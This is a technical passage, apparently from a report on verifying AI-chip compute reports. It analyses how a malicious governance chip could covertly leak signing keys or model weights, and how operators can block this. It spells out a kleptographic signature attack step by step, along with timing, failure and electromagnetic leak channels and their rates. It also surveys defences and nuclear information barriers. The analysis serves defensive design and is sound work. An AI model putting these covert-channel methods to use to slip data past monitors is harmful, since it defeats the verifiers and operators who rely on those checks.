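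Simmons demonstrated this method on the ElGamal signature scheme, an ancestor of ECDSA. Its serious drawback for an ordinary sender is that a receiver who knows the signing key can also forge the sender's signatures. This doesn't matter to a chipmaker that installs the attestation key at the factory and keeps a copy, since it could forge signatures anyway. A government could demand the copies, or a thief could steal them.

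Having the chip generate its own key may not solve this. O'Connor (2020), in *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques*, quotes Tim Ruffing's warning about hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys. A manufacturer could make each device compute its keys from a counter and a secret that the manufacturer knows. The keys would look random to everyone else.

If each of 10,000 chips signs an hourly report, the signatures could carry 61 million hidden bits a day, 32 times as many as the 8-bit utilisation readings they would accompany. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take over 350 years. With 100,000 chips each signing a report every minute, it would take about seven months.

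### Leaking without the signing key

A receiver who does not know d can still read r, which is part of the signature. As in the earlier example of a signed compute total that leaks one bit, the chip can redraw k until r ends in the bits to be sent. According to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, sending n bits this way takes about 2^n tries, so 10 bits take about a thousand. At 10,000 tries per second, 20 bits would take under two minutes, 30 bits about 30 hours and 40 bits about three and a half years.

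The search doesn't have to delay the report, because r depends on k but not on the report's content, so a chip that signs once a day can search all day in advance. At the same speed, it could hide 29 bits in each signature and leak a 256-bit key in nine days.

Poorly chosen parameters make the problem worse. Anderson and colleagues found that anyone can recover part of k from an ElGamal signature if the size of the underlying group, the set of numbers in which the scheme calculates, has many small factors. With one pair of numbers from a US government standard, this channel would carry more than 160 bits per signature. A group of prime size, such as the one ECDSA uses, does not have this weakness.

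The cost of 2^n tries looks like a natural limit on a chip whose key nobody else knows. Young and Yung, in *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed how to get around it. They use the name *kleptography* for building a cryptographic device so that it secretly leaks its keys to an attacker and to nobody else. The attacker picks a secret number a and puts only the matching public key, A = aG, into the chip. In simplified form, the attack needs two signatures:

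1. The chip signs the first report with a truly random k₁. Anyone who checks the signature obtains the point k₁G along the way.
2. The chip computes the point k₁A and hashes it to get k₂, which it uses to sign the second report.
3. The attacker multiplies k₁G by a. The result is the same point, because a × k₁G = k₁ × aG = k₁A. Hashing it gives k₂.
4. From k₂ and the second signature (r₂, s₂) on a report with hash h₂, the attacker computes the signing key d = (s₂ × k₂ − h₂)/r₂ modulo q.

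From the third signature on, the attacker can read 256 bits from each signature. Young and Yung carried out the attack on DSA, the older standard on which ECDSA is based, and also found a way to hide 160 bits of the sender's choice in the same two signatures. An engineer who took the chip apart would find A but not a, which is needed to read the leaks. Young and Yung concluded that users should base their trust in a cryptographic device on where it comes from, not on its tamper resistance.

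### Substituted algorithms that look normal

Encrypted reports can also carry hidden messages. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies *algorithm-substitution attacks*, in which someone replaces an encryption program with one that leaks information to an attacker. Many encryption methods begin each message with a random 128-bit value. The substitute program can replace this value with part of the user's key, encrypted under the attacker's key. Properly encrypted data looks random, so the change is hard to notice, and two messages are enough to leak a 256-bit key.

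Bellare and colleagues also described an attack that works on nearly any encryption method that makes random choices. The program encrypts the same message repeatedly until a secret function of the result matches the next bit of the user's key. They proved that users can't distinguish these outputs from honest ones without the attacker's key, even if they know their own keys. An operator therefore can't use statistical tests on a chip's messages to determine whether they hide information.

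Reducing the randomness doesn't help much either. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) showed that an attacker can extract the signing key from a broad class of signature schemes even if each signature uses only one random bit.

### Formats without spare fields

The operator's first defence is to know what every bit of a report should be. In Simmons's treaty scheme, the party carrying a message checked that it was "precisely what he expected". For the operator to do the same, the report format has to fix the order and length of the fields, set unused bits to zero and leave out optional text. Bellare and colleagues point out that if padding can vary in length, the choice of length can carry a user's key.

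Serial numbers can also carry hidden messages. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) examined the small USB tokens that people use to log in to websites. Each login message contains a counter, but the standard requires only that the counter go up. A malicious token could increase it by 5 to send one hidden message and by 6 to send another. If the counter must go up by exactly one each time, the operator can predict its value.

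Encryption is easier to handle outside the chip. The chip can give the operator a signed report in plain text, and the operator can check it and then encrypt it for the verifier with its own software. Outsiders still can't read the report, and the chip no longer makes the random choices that encryption requires. The signature is then the only part the operator cannot predict.

### Signatures with one valid value

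In some signature schemes, each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. If the operator has checked the report and the signature is valid, the chip could not have chosen a different signature, so it cannot have hidden a message in that choice. This holds regardless of what is inside the chip or who knows its key. Ateniese and colleagues proved that such schemes resist every substituted signing algorithm that still produces valid signatures, and Bellare and colleagues proved a similar result for encryption.

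These proofs assume that invalid outputs never reach the attacker. Ateniese and colleagues discuss a signer that behaves normally until it receives one particular message, then responds with its secret key. A verifier that sends challenges to a chip could send that message. The operator can block the response by checking every signature before forwarding it, because the key isn't a valid signature.

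Unique signatures are practical today. Ateniese and colleagues count them among the fastest and best-established schemes. One example is BLS, which is common in cryptocurrency systems. The main drawback is that a large quantum computer could forge BLS signatures. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, two signature standards the US government adopted to withstand such computers, allow many valid signatures per message. An agreement that has to last for decades may therefore need another way to prevent hidden messages.

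### Random numbers that follow a rule

ECDSA can also work without fresh randomness. A common variant computes k from the private key d and the report's hash, so a chip that follows this rule always produces the same signature for the same report. But the operator can't check that the chip followed the rule without knowing d. Anyone who knows d can forge reports, so the verifier would never give the operator that key.

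Having the chip sign the same report twice and checking that the signatures match proves little, because a malicious chip can also compute k by a fixed rule. Its rule can pick a k whose signature leaks the desired bits, and the two signatures will still match. Ateniese and colleagues confirm that their attacks extend to schemes where signing is deterministic but a report can have more than one valid signature.

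Simmons described a partial solution for systems in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. They use a new key for each message and, once the message arrives, give that key to the party relaying it. That party can then check what it carried but cannot use the old key to forge the next message. An operator could audit its chips this way, but it would discover a leak only after the secret had been sent.

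### Random numbers from both sides

The operator can also take part in choosing k. Neither side should be able to control the result, so they use a *coin-flip protocol*, in which each side commits to a number before it sees the other's. For ECDSA it works as follows:

1. The operator's computer picks a random number n and sends the chip a hash of it. The operator can't change n afterwards, but the hash does not reveal it.
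2. The chip picks k and sends back the point kG, which commits it to k.
3. The operator's computer reveals n, and the chip checks it against the hash.
4. The chip signs with k′ = k + H(kG, n), where H is a hash function.
5. The operator's computer adds H(kG, n) × G to kG, which must give k′G, and checks that r comes from this point.

The formula in step 4 is from *Nonce blinding protocol for hardware wallets and airgapped signers*, a proposal tested on a commercial hardware wallet. The wallet software that Blockstream's *Anti-Exfil* describes uses the same idea. Because the chip fixes k before it receives n, it can't control k′. The operator sees kG but can't work out k, so it can't compute the signing key d. Someone who holds a copy of d can still recover k′, but k′ is only a random number.

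The chip can still send either of two valid signatures, since (r, q − s) is valid whenever (r, s) is. The operator's computer can remove this choice by always forwarding the one with the smaller second value.

Dauterman and colleagues built a full system of this kind for login tokens. It runs on tokens that Google employees already use, and a login takes the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23. The token produces an ordinary ECDSA signature, so websites need no changes, and a verifier of AI chips would not have to change its software either.

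Their token and browser also create the signing key together, which addresses Ruffing's concern about keys the manufacturer can predict. An AI chip could do the same with the operator's computer at installation, but the verifier would need evidence that the new key belongs to a genuine chip. The chip could use its factory key to sign a statement to that effect before it has handled any secrets. After that, the operator would refuse to forward anything signed with the factory key.

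Once it learns n, the chip can still abort a signature if k′ would not carry the hidden message. With unlimited retries, it could keep aborting until k′ does, and again leak n bits in about 2^n attempts. Dauterman and colleagues therefore advise users to discard a token the first time it fails. Under that rule, a chip used T times can fail at any one of those uses or not at all, which conveys log₂(T + 1) bits. For hourly reports over a year, that is about 13 bits.

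*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies coin flips to the network traffic of a whole data centre. Each side commits to a string of bits, and the shared result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, so the result is random as long as at least one string is. If spying by the chip were the only concern, the operator could choose the bits alone. Both sides must contribute because the verifier also fears that the operator will smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

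### Reverse firewalls

Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz proposed the *cryptographic reverse firewall*, which sits between a possibly malicious device and the outside world and removes hidden messages from what the device sends. The operator would own the firewall. Ateniese and colleagues designed one for *re-randomisable* signatures, which anyone can convert into a different valid signature on the same message. Their firewall checks each signature, then replaces it with one chosen at random from all the valid signatures on that message.

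This firewall needs only the chip's public key, so the operator can't use it to forge reports, and an intruder who breaks into it finds no secret. The chip also doesn't have to exchange messages, as it would for a coin flip. But ECDSA signatures can't be re-randomised in this way, so the chip and the verifier would both have to use a different signature scheme.

Ateniese and colleagues proved that such a firewall must shut down permanently when it receives an invalid signature. Otherwise the chip could send a valid signature for 1 and an invalid one for 0, and an observer could read the message from which reports were missing. Hourly reports could then leak 8,760 bits a year instead of 13. However, a single accidental fault would also stop the reports permanently.

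Firewalls for more complex protocols are still a research topic. In *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world*, Niot (2025) extends them to encryption key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers, and notes that practical designs have proved difficult in recent work.

### The randomness in zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof that a compute total is below a limit does not rule out hidden messages. The guarantee that the verifier learns nothing beyond the claim applies only when the prover follows the protocol, so it doesn't stop a malicious prover from leaking secrets in the proof.

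In Schnorr's method of proving knowledge of a private key d, the prover picks a random k and sends kG. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers with s = k + c × d modulo q. The random k hides d, but a malicious prover can put a message in k, as in ECDSA. The prover needs a new random k each time, because if it used the same k for two challenges, the verifier could subtract the answers to get (c₁ − c₂) × d and calculate d. Schnorr signatures use the same procedure with a hash in place of the verifier's challenge, and Young and Yung's attack works on them.

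Proofs about larger computations can have more room for hidden data. In Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, the prover picks two random numbers of about 250 bits each. Other systems produce proofs of tens or hundreds of kilobytes with many more random values. A reverse firewall can remove hidden data from some of these proofs. For example, anyone can re-randomise a Groth16 proof. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also showed how to convert any two-party protocol into an equivalent one that a reverse firewall can protect.

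If a sealed chip produces the proof and sends it to the verifier, the chip could hide a message in the proof's random numbers, as it could in a signature's. The chip could instead give its signed total to the operator, whose own computer would prove to the verifier that it holds a validly signed total below the limit. The chip's signature would never leave the building, and the operator would choose all the randomness in the proof. The operator would have to trust its proving software, but it could write or inspect that software itself.

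A chip can also prove to the operator that it followed a rule. In Dauterman and colleagues' system, the token sends the browser a proof that it derived a website's key correctly. The browser checks the proof and forwards only the key, so any message hidden in the proof stops at the browser.

### False values in permitted fields

Under all these remedies, the chip still determines what the report contains. A signature is just as valid on a false total, and a zero-knowledge proof is just as convincing when the reading is false. As with reports that contain added noise, the chip can hide a message by choosing among values that the operator can't rule out.

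Suppose the true total is 5.0 × 10^25 operations and the operator's own records are accurate to within 3%. In a report to two significant figures, the chip could give 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1 × 10^25 without contradicting those records, and its choice could convey up to 1.6 bits of hidden information. If the report gave the total down to the last operation, about 3 × 10^24 values would be consistent with the records, and the choice among them could convey 81 bits.

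The operator can remove this freedom for quantities it can measure as well as the chip can. The operator would calculate the figure, as in Lampson's proposal for the service's bill, and the chip would only sign it or refuse. Some readings have no independent source. Cankaya and colleagues list chip temperatures, fan speeds and precise timestamps among the data that their gateway cannot verify, and leave the agreement's rules to limit how much of this data may be sent out. A temperature reported to a thousandth of a degree can carry about ten more bits of hidden data than one rounded to the nearest degree, and the operator has to count all of those bits as residual capacity.

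## Leaks through timing, failures and physical emissions

A device that controls when it sends a report can leak information through the timing, even if the operator can predict every bit of the report. If a receiver can distinguish M possible sending times, the timing can carry up to log₂(M) bits per report. Fixed formats and unique signatures don't prevent this.

Suppose a device must report once an hour, at any time within the hour, and a receiver can distinguish 1,000 slots of 3.6 seconds each. The timing of each report can then carry log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, which adds up to 240 bits a day. A 256-bit key would leak in just over a day, but a terabyte of weights would take about 90 million years. Even 10,000 chips that each leaked a different part of the weights would need about 9,000 years.

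If the receiver's clock were precise enough to distinguish millisecond slots, there would be 3,600 times as many slots, but each report would carry only about 22 bits instead of 10. The number of reports matters much more. If the device could send as many as it liked, it could use each of the 1,000 slots to send a 1 by reporting or a 0 by staying silent, and leak 1,000 bits an hour. An agreement therefore has to fix how many reports a device sends as well as what they contain.

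### Missing answers, retries and faked faults

If every report has to leave at one exact moment, M is 1 and the timing carries log₂(1) = 0 bits. But the device can still leak information by failing to report. This adds little when there are 1,000 slots, because a missing report is just a 1,001st possibility. With a single slot, the device can send one bit an hour by either reporting or not, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in 11 days.

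Retries and error messages can also leak information. A device allowed three retries can succeed on any of four attempts or fail completely, and these five outcomes can carry about 2.3 bits. If a report either succeeds or fails with one of 16 error codes, there are 17 possible outcomes, which can carry about 4.1 bits. The operator can remove most of this leakage by keeping retries inside the building and replacing every error code with the same "no report" message.

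Honest hardware also fails sometimes, so an agreement can't forbid failures, but it can set a budget for them. If a device sends n reports a year and may miss at most k, the pattern of gaps can carry at most

log₂[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] bits,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i reports go missing. For hourly reports, n is 8,760.

| Missed reports allowed per year | Maximum hidden bits per year | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
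|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | About 20 years |
| 5 | 59 | Over 4 years |
| 10 | 109 | Over 2 years |
| 27 | 260 | Under a year |

A device that misses 27 reports a year still delivers 99.7% of them, and few engineers would find that suspicious. Reporting less often reduces how much a device can leak this way. A device that reports once a month can leak at most 12 bits a year through missing reports, however many it is allowed to miss.

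Some honest chips will also exceed a strict budget. From Meta's records of training its Llama 3 model, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours a chip runs, or about one every six years. If failures are independent, about 140 of 10,000 honest chips would fail at least twice in a year and exceed a budget of one. The operator could afford to replace that many. But this rate covers only hardware faults that interrupted training, and software faults in a new reporting system may well be more common.

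Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that a gateway could add fake failures that outsiders can't distinguish from real ones. If the operator's gateway withheld one report in a hundred at random, a receiver could no longer be sure that a gap came from the device. The sender could still get its message through by repeating it, so the method would only slow the leak. The verifier would also have to accept the gaps, which could let an operator withhold reports it wanted to hide.

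### Fixed schedules and re-timing

An honest device can leak information through timing by accident. For example, a program that compares a guess with a secret code one character at a time, and stops at the first mismatch, takes longer the more characters it matches before stopping. *Constant-time computation* prevents this by performing the same steps whatever the secret is. It protects an honest device from outside observers, but it can't stop a malicious device from leaking information through deliberate delays.

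*Can We Prove Time Protection?*, a 2019 paper on whether machine-checked proofs could rule out timing leaks, describes a case close to that of governance hardware. An encryption unit receives secrets and sends out only encrypted text, but a Trojan inside it leaks the secrets through the timing of the output by varying the unit's speed. The remedy is to pass on messages at times fixed in advance.

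With re-timing, the operator enforces these times from outside the device, so it doesn't need to trust what is inside. A simple gateway that the operator owns can do this for hourly reports:

1. The device hands its report to the gateway some minutes before the deadline.
2. The gateway checks the report's format and signature.
3. At the deadline, by its own clock, the gateway sends the report. If no valid report has arrived, it sends a "no report" message of the same length.

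A device could also hide data in the exact shape or strength of its pulses, so the gateway should generate a new electrical or optical signal rather than pass on the old one. Cankaya and colleagues' design for a whole data centre includes a re-timing stage, controlled by the operator, even on the link that carries hashes to the verifier.

The gateway also has to send the reports in a fixed order. If 10,000 chips report every hour and the gateway forwards their reports as they arrive, there are 10,000! (10,000 factorial) possible orders. Chips working together could leak about 118,000 bits an hour by choosing the order in which they report. Sorting the reports by serial number before sending them removes this channel and takes very little computation.

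Delaying an hourly report by a few minutes does no harm. Re-timing causes problems when someone is waiting for the answer, or when how long the device's work will take can't be predicted.

### Limiting the leak when work takes an unpredictable time

A device that has to prove something about a training run may need a minute or several hours. The operator could hold every answer for as long as the slowest case takes, but every answer would then be slow. Adding random delays is faster but gives weaker protection. Venkat Anantharam and Sergio Verdú studied a queue that holds each message for a random time before handling the next, and *Covert Bits Through Queues* (2016) summarises their results. They found that when holding times are exponentially distributed, message timing can carry at most about 0.53 bits per average holding time. No other distribution with the same average has a lower limit,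 according to *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014). A gateway with exponentially distributed holding times averaging one minute could therefore leak up to about 760 bits a day if the device could send unlimited messages.

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that surrounds a system and delays its outputs so that their timing carries no more than a chosen amount of information. The mitigator predicts when to release each output, and the timing reveals information only when an output isn't ready by its predicted time. The mitigator can penalize such a miss by releasing later outputs more slowly.

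Suppose the device starts by releasing one output per second and doubles the interval after every miss. The second miss must come at least 2 seconds after the first, the third at least 4 seconds after the second, and so on. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so it can contain at most 24 misses. Each can happen at no more than 31.5 million different moments and so carries at most 25 bits, which limits the total leak to 600 bits a year. If the interval didn't double after a miss, the device could leak 31.5 million bits a year. However, doubling the interval also slows the device down, and after 24 misses it would answer only once every 194 days.

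A limit of 600 bits a year is still more than twice the length of a key. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011) tightened such limits in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* by basing the predictions on any public information, such as the kind of request. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the total leak then grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Their method suits a governance device that answers several kinds of question, because the predicted response time can be longer for a long proof than for a simple status report.

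### The conflict with location checks

Location checks use the reply time as evidence, so re-timing replies can make them useless. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains how to convert a delay into a distance. If a reply returns after R milliseconds and signals travel v kilometres per millisecond, the chip can be at most v × R/2 kilometres away. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. The higher figure is safer for the verifier, because an operator might use a radio link faster than fibre. But IAPS warns that chips located where their operators say they are would then often fail the test, perhaps more than half the time, because internet routes are slow and indirect.

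If a gateway holds a reply for 10 milliseconds, the maximum distance grows by 300 × 10/2 = 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 1,000 kilometres at the speed in fibre. At the vacuum speed, a delay of 133 milliseconds adds about 20,000 kilometres, half the Earth's circumference, so the check no longer rules out any place on Earth.

The verifier could subtract the delay if it knew the true figure. But an operator could declare a buffer delay of 10 milliseconds, build a buffer that adds none, and move the chip up to 1,500 kilometres farther away. The verifier would therefore have to inspect or trust the gateway, even though the operator needs to control it.

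Ordinary networks already make the bound loose. According to *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes authorising chips over the 5G mobile network, each reply passes through the host computer's software, its network card and internet routers, so the time limit has to allow for varying delays in all of them. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, although the cities are relatively close. A signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum could reach anywhere on Earth and return in that time, so the measurement doesn't limit where the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a more useful test, which used reply times to rule out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one.

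A loose limit also lets a malicious chip leak more information through the timing of its replies. If its replies can vary by 3 milliseconds and a landmark can distinguish steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each reply can carry log₂(30), or 4.9 bits. Hourly checks would leak up to 118 bits a day. Checking monthly would reduce this to at most 59 bits a year, but a smuggled chip could then be gone for a month before anyone noticed.

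The operator can stop the chip from leaking information through reply times and still show that it is outside a forbidden area, if the landmark is close and the forbidden area is far away. Qingdao in China is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, according to IAPS, so a reply that reaches a landmark in Seoul within 4 milliseconds of the challenge can't have come from Qingdao, even at the speed of light. Suppose the operator's gateway in Seoul returns every reply exactly 3 milliseconds after it receives the challenge, which leaves 1 millisecond for the journey to and from the landmark. The chip can no longer vary the delay, and the verifier doesn't have to trust that the gateway waits 3 milliseconds, because the whole exchange still fits within the 4-millisecond limit. The chip must sign in under 3 milliseconds, and late replies must count against its failure budget.

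Petrie and colleagues propose a similar delay, but to hide a device's exact position. The device would slow its replies until they only just confirmed that it was in the right region. If the aim is to prevent hidden messages, the operator's gateway should add the delay instead, because a malicious device could encode a message in the delay it chose.

This method fails near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the whole exchange would have to take less than 0.7 milliseconds. In such places, the landmark could be inside the data centre, on the chip's side of the gateway. It would measure reply times without buffering and send out only a verdict, on schedule. Petrie and colleagues describe such a claim, "this device is in an allowable area", which does not reveal even a rough position. The verifier would need other evidence that the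 landmark had not moved, and the operator would have one more foreign device in its building.

This risk gets little attention in proposals for location checks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and "not invasive". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 and says the checks would not expose the data a chip processes. Both assessments are fair for an honest chip, since nobody has to enter the building and the reply contains no data, but a malicious chip could still signal through the timing of its replies. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. If the third party passed on only verdicts,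 it would still see the exact reply times, but the verifier would not.

### Leaks through shared memory

Timing can also carry secrets into a governance circuit. A meter may be allowed to read only a counter, but if it shares memory with the AI chip, it can detect when its own requests are delayed. A hidden sender in the AI chip can create those delays to encode secrets.

A simple case shows how much this can carry. Suppose the meter and the AI chip take turns to use the memory, each turn lasts one slot, and a party with nothing to do loses its turn. The meter always has a request waiting. Its requests finish one slot apart if the AI chip skips its turn and two slots apart if it doesn't. Let N(t) be the number of different patterns that fit into t slots. Each pattern ends with a gap of one or two slots, so

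N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, at each step. The capacity is therefore log₂(1.618), or 0.69 bits per slot, which matches a published result that the 2014 study of schedulers cites. Memory systems handle many millions of requests per second, so the theoretical limit in bits per second is very high.

Measured rates are lower but still high enough to leak a whole model. *BandwidthBreach* (2023) describes programs on an Intel desktop processor that shared no memory but signalled by competing for the bandwidth of the cache, the fast memory close to the processor cores. They reached about 10 million bits per second with an error rate below 5%. A governance circuit receiving data at this rate would collect a terabyte in about nine days. It would still need a way to send the data out, but it could search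 the data for a key and leak only that.

Reserving memory turns for each party removes the channel. If the AI chip's turn passes unused when it has nothing to do, the meter's requests always finish two slots apart. This wastes memory time, but a rough limit on each party's share isn't enough. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* makes this point about an Intel feature that controls memory bandwidth only approximately. Giving the meter its own small memory is simpler, because a meter needs to store very little.

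### What electromagnetic studies recovered

A device can also leak information without using the network. Changing currents in a chip produce radio waves, and two recent studies tested what an attacker could learn from the waves that Nvidia chips emit.

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a radio receiver small enough to fit in a backpack to recover the architecture, but not the weights, of neural networks running on five models of consumer chip. The chips' memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves, and each memory access changes the strength of those waves. Different kinds of layer use memory differently, so the signal shows which kind is running.

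From a metre away, their system identified the type of layer correctly 97.6% of the time, averaged over 260 networks that were not used to train it. It estimated settings such as layer size with 94% accuracy. On one of the chips, the accuracy for layer types was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. A concrete wall made little difference. The recordings lasted about a tenth of a second on average.

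These results depended on favourable conditions. The system worked best when the attacker had trained it on the same model of chip as the target, and its accuracy in identifying layer types fell to about 70% when the two chips came from different generations. Xiao and colleagues tested single computers, not a data centre with thousands of chips that all emit similar signals. They suggest that several antennas could separate the signals of multiple chips but have not tried it.

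Weights are much harder to recover. In the near-field part of *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues held a probe directly over the exposed silicon of a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin Nano. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network, using inputs chosen to make the task easier. For one of them, they needed only about 10,000 recordings.

Horvath and colleagues' far-field test used a consumer RTX 4090 running a language model with a billion parameters, with an antenna 100 centimetres away behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They conclude that weights leak at this distance but that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. The antenna clearly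 picked up the number of tokens the model generated, which was easier to detect than the weights.

### How a governance circuit could use these emissions

Both studies measured unintentional signals from chips. Deliberate signals are much easier to receive, because the sender can choose a strong signal and repeat it until the receiver reads it correctly. Averaging 10,000 repetitions reduces random noise by a factor of 100.

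A governance circuit could influence the emissions through each resource it shares with the accelerator:

- Power: the circuit could switch idle logic on and off. This would change the current that the voltage regulators supply and also appear on the power cable, where Gargiulo and Kulp could distinguish training from other work.
- Clock: a licence mechanism that can slow the chip already controls its speed. Horvath and colleagues saw the RTX 4090's clock move between 2,565 and 2,865 megahertz as the load changed, and a radio receiver can follow such changes.
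- Memory: the circuit could request data it doesn't need. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that a receiver several metres away could detect the extra traffic.

A circuit that sent ten bits per second through timing, failures or physical emissions would leak a 256-bit key in about 26 seconds. Nobody has demonstrated such a circuit in governance hardware, so the rate is only an illustration.

The receiver doesn't have to be nearby. If the chip serves a language model to the public, a circuit that can slow the chip by a few milliseconds can also delay the model's answers. A customer anywhere in the world could ask questions and time the replies. Re-timing the governance reports would not affect this channel, so the operator would also have to re-time the answers to customers, as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does.

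### Shielding and separation

Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to solve the far-field problem. A shield that weakens radio waves by 60 decibels cuts their power by a factor of a million. Because power falls with the square of the distance, the same receiver would have to be about 1,000 times closer, so a range of six metres would shrink to six millimetres outside the shield. A better antenna or a longer recording could recover some of that range. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the signals or running dummy networks alongside the real one, but jamming can disrupt Wi-Fi, and dummy networks can make the real one much slower.

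A shield has openings for power, cooling and data. Signals can travel out along the cables unless filters block them. Cankaya and colleagues list power lines and heat among the paths that their gateway can't control. Shielding also doesn't stop a governance device inside the enclosure from picking up the AI chip's emissions, and that device may be millimetres from the chip.

Separating the meter from the accelerator addresses that problem. A meter with its own power supply, clock and memory has few ways to change the accelerator's emissions, and distance and internal shielding make it harder for the meter to pick up secrets. Some governance functions can't be separated. A circuit that enforces licences has to be able to slow or stop the chip, though the operator can insist that it do so in only one fixed way and that each use count against a budget. The operator can't keep a guarantee processor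 away from the secrets, but can require it to pass on all data after the same fixed delay.

Some proposed devices would also need to send or receive signals through the shield. *5G CATS* describes an earlier design, PowerCATS, that would locate and disable chips with signals over the power line. A filter that stopped leaks along the cable could also stop these signals, and a metal enclosure could block a 5G link. An operator who wanted to control every path by which data could leave would have to route such links through its own gateway, where any buffering would again make the measured distance less certain.

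## Information barriers, from warhead inspection to AI chips

A guarantee processor has to examine a training run's traffic to certify that the run stayed within a limit. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector can't confirm that a warhead is real without measuring it, and the measurement reveals details of its design. The researchers' solution is the *information barrier*, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, often a yes or no.

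An inspection with a barrier has four steps:

1. A sensor takes the secret measurement inside a closed housing.
2. A processor in the same housing runs a calculation that both sides agreed on in advance.
3. The device shows the result, for example with a green or a red light.
4. The device erases the measurement.

A compute report that states only whether a total is under the limit could come from the same kind of device.

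### Attributes and templates

According to *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015), treaties between the United States and Russia have mainly counted missiles and bombers, and have counted warheads only indirectly. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual warheads before a state dismantled them. Otherwise the state could dismantle dummies and keep the real weapons.

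All nuclear warheads contain radioactive material, so a detector can record a gamma spectrum, which shows how many gamma rays arrive at each energy. The spectrum depends on which isotopes the warhead contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. It is useful as evidence because it depends on these details, but nuclear states keep them secret. In arms control, the state that owns the warhead is the *host* and the other side is the *inspector*. They correspond to the operator and the verifier of AI chips.

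In the *attribute* approach, the device checks a list of properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether the amount meets a threshold. The two sides negotiate the list and the thresholds beforehand. The attributes have to describe real warheads, so the list may itself be sensitive (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). A threshold far below the true amount of plutonium would reveal little, but a crude fake could pass it. The inspector also has to characterise the object without fully knowing its layout, a difficulty Göttsche and Kirchner examined in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (2014). Material around the plutonium absorbs some of the radiation, so the same amount of plutonium can produce different readings.

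In the *template* approach, the device compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector might pick one at random from a deployed missile. Nobody then has to define what makes a warhead genuine, and the comparison can be very simple. The best-known template system, TRIS from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, needs only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). It was developed from a system that the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in their containers. But someone has to store the template between inspections, and the template is secret too.

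Both approaches have equivalents for AI chips. A limit on training compute is an attribute, and it can reveal something about the operator's plans, just as a plutonium threshold reveals something about a warhead. Checking that a chip runs an approved program is closer to matching a template.

### What the host and the inspector each need to know

The host has to be confident that the device will not leak secrets, deliberately or through a malfunction. The inspector has to be confident that a green light reflects a true measurement and not a switch the host installed. Arms-control researchers call the host's checks *certification* and the inspector's *authentication*. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, sums up both tasks as making sure that the equipment does what the parties agreed and "has no additional functionality". *Nuclear Disarmament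 Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that a hidden function could pass secrets to the inspectors or clear a fake warhead.

The two kinds of check interfere with each other. Suppose the inspector builds the device, and the host takes it to a laboratory for a month to look for a hidden transmitter. This may satisfy the host, but the inspector no longer knows whether the returned device is the one it built. If the inspector then takes the device home to check it again, the host has to repeat its own check. Brotz therefore counts the last party to have had sole control of a device as its provider, even if that party bought it from an ordinary shop.

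The same difficulty arises after the inspection. The inspector may want to take the device apart to check that the host didn't tamper with it, but the device has held secret measurements, so the host has good reason to keep or destroy it. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) trace the whole dilemma to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the data.

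Both sides can reduce the problem by assembling the device together and staying with it until the inspection is over. They can also build many copies, use one, and let each side take others home to dismantle. Dismantling the others helps only if all the copies are identical. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that there is no known way to prove that two advanced chips are the same.

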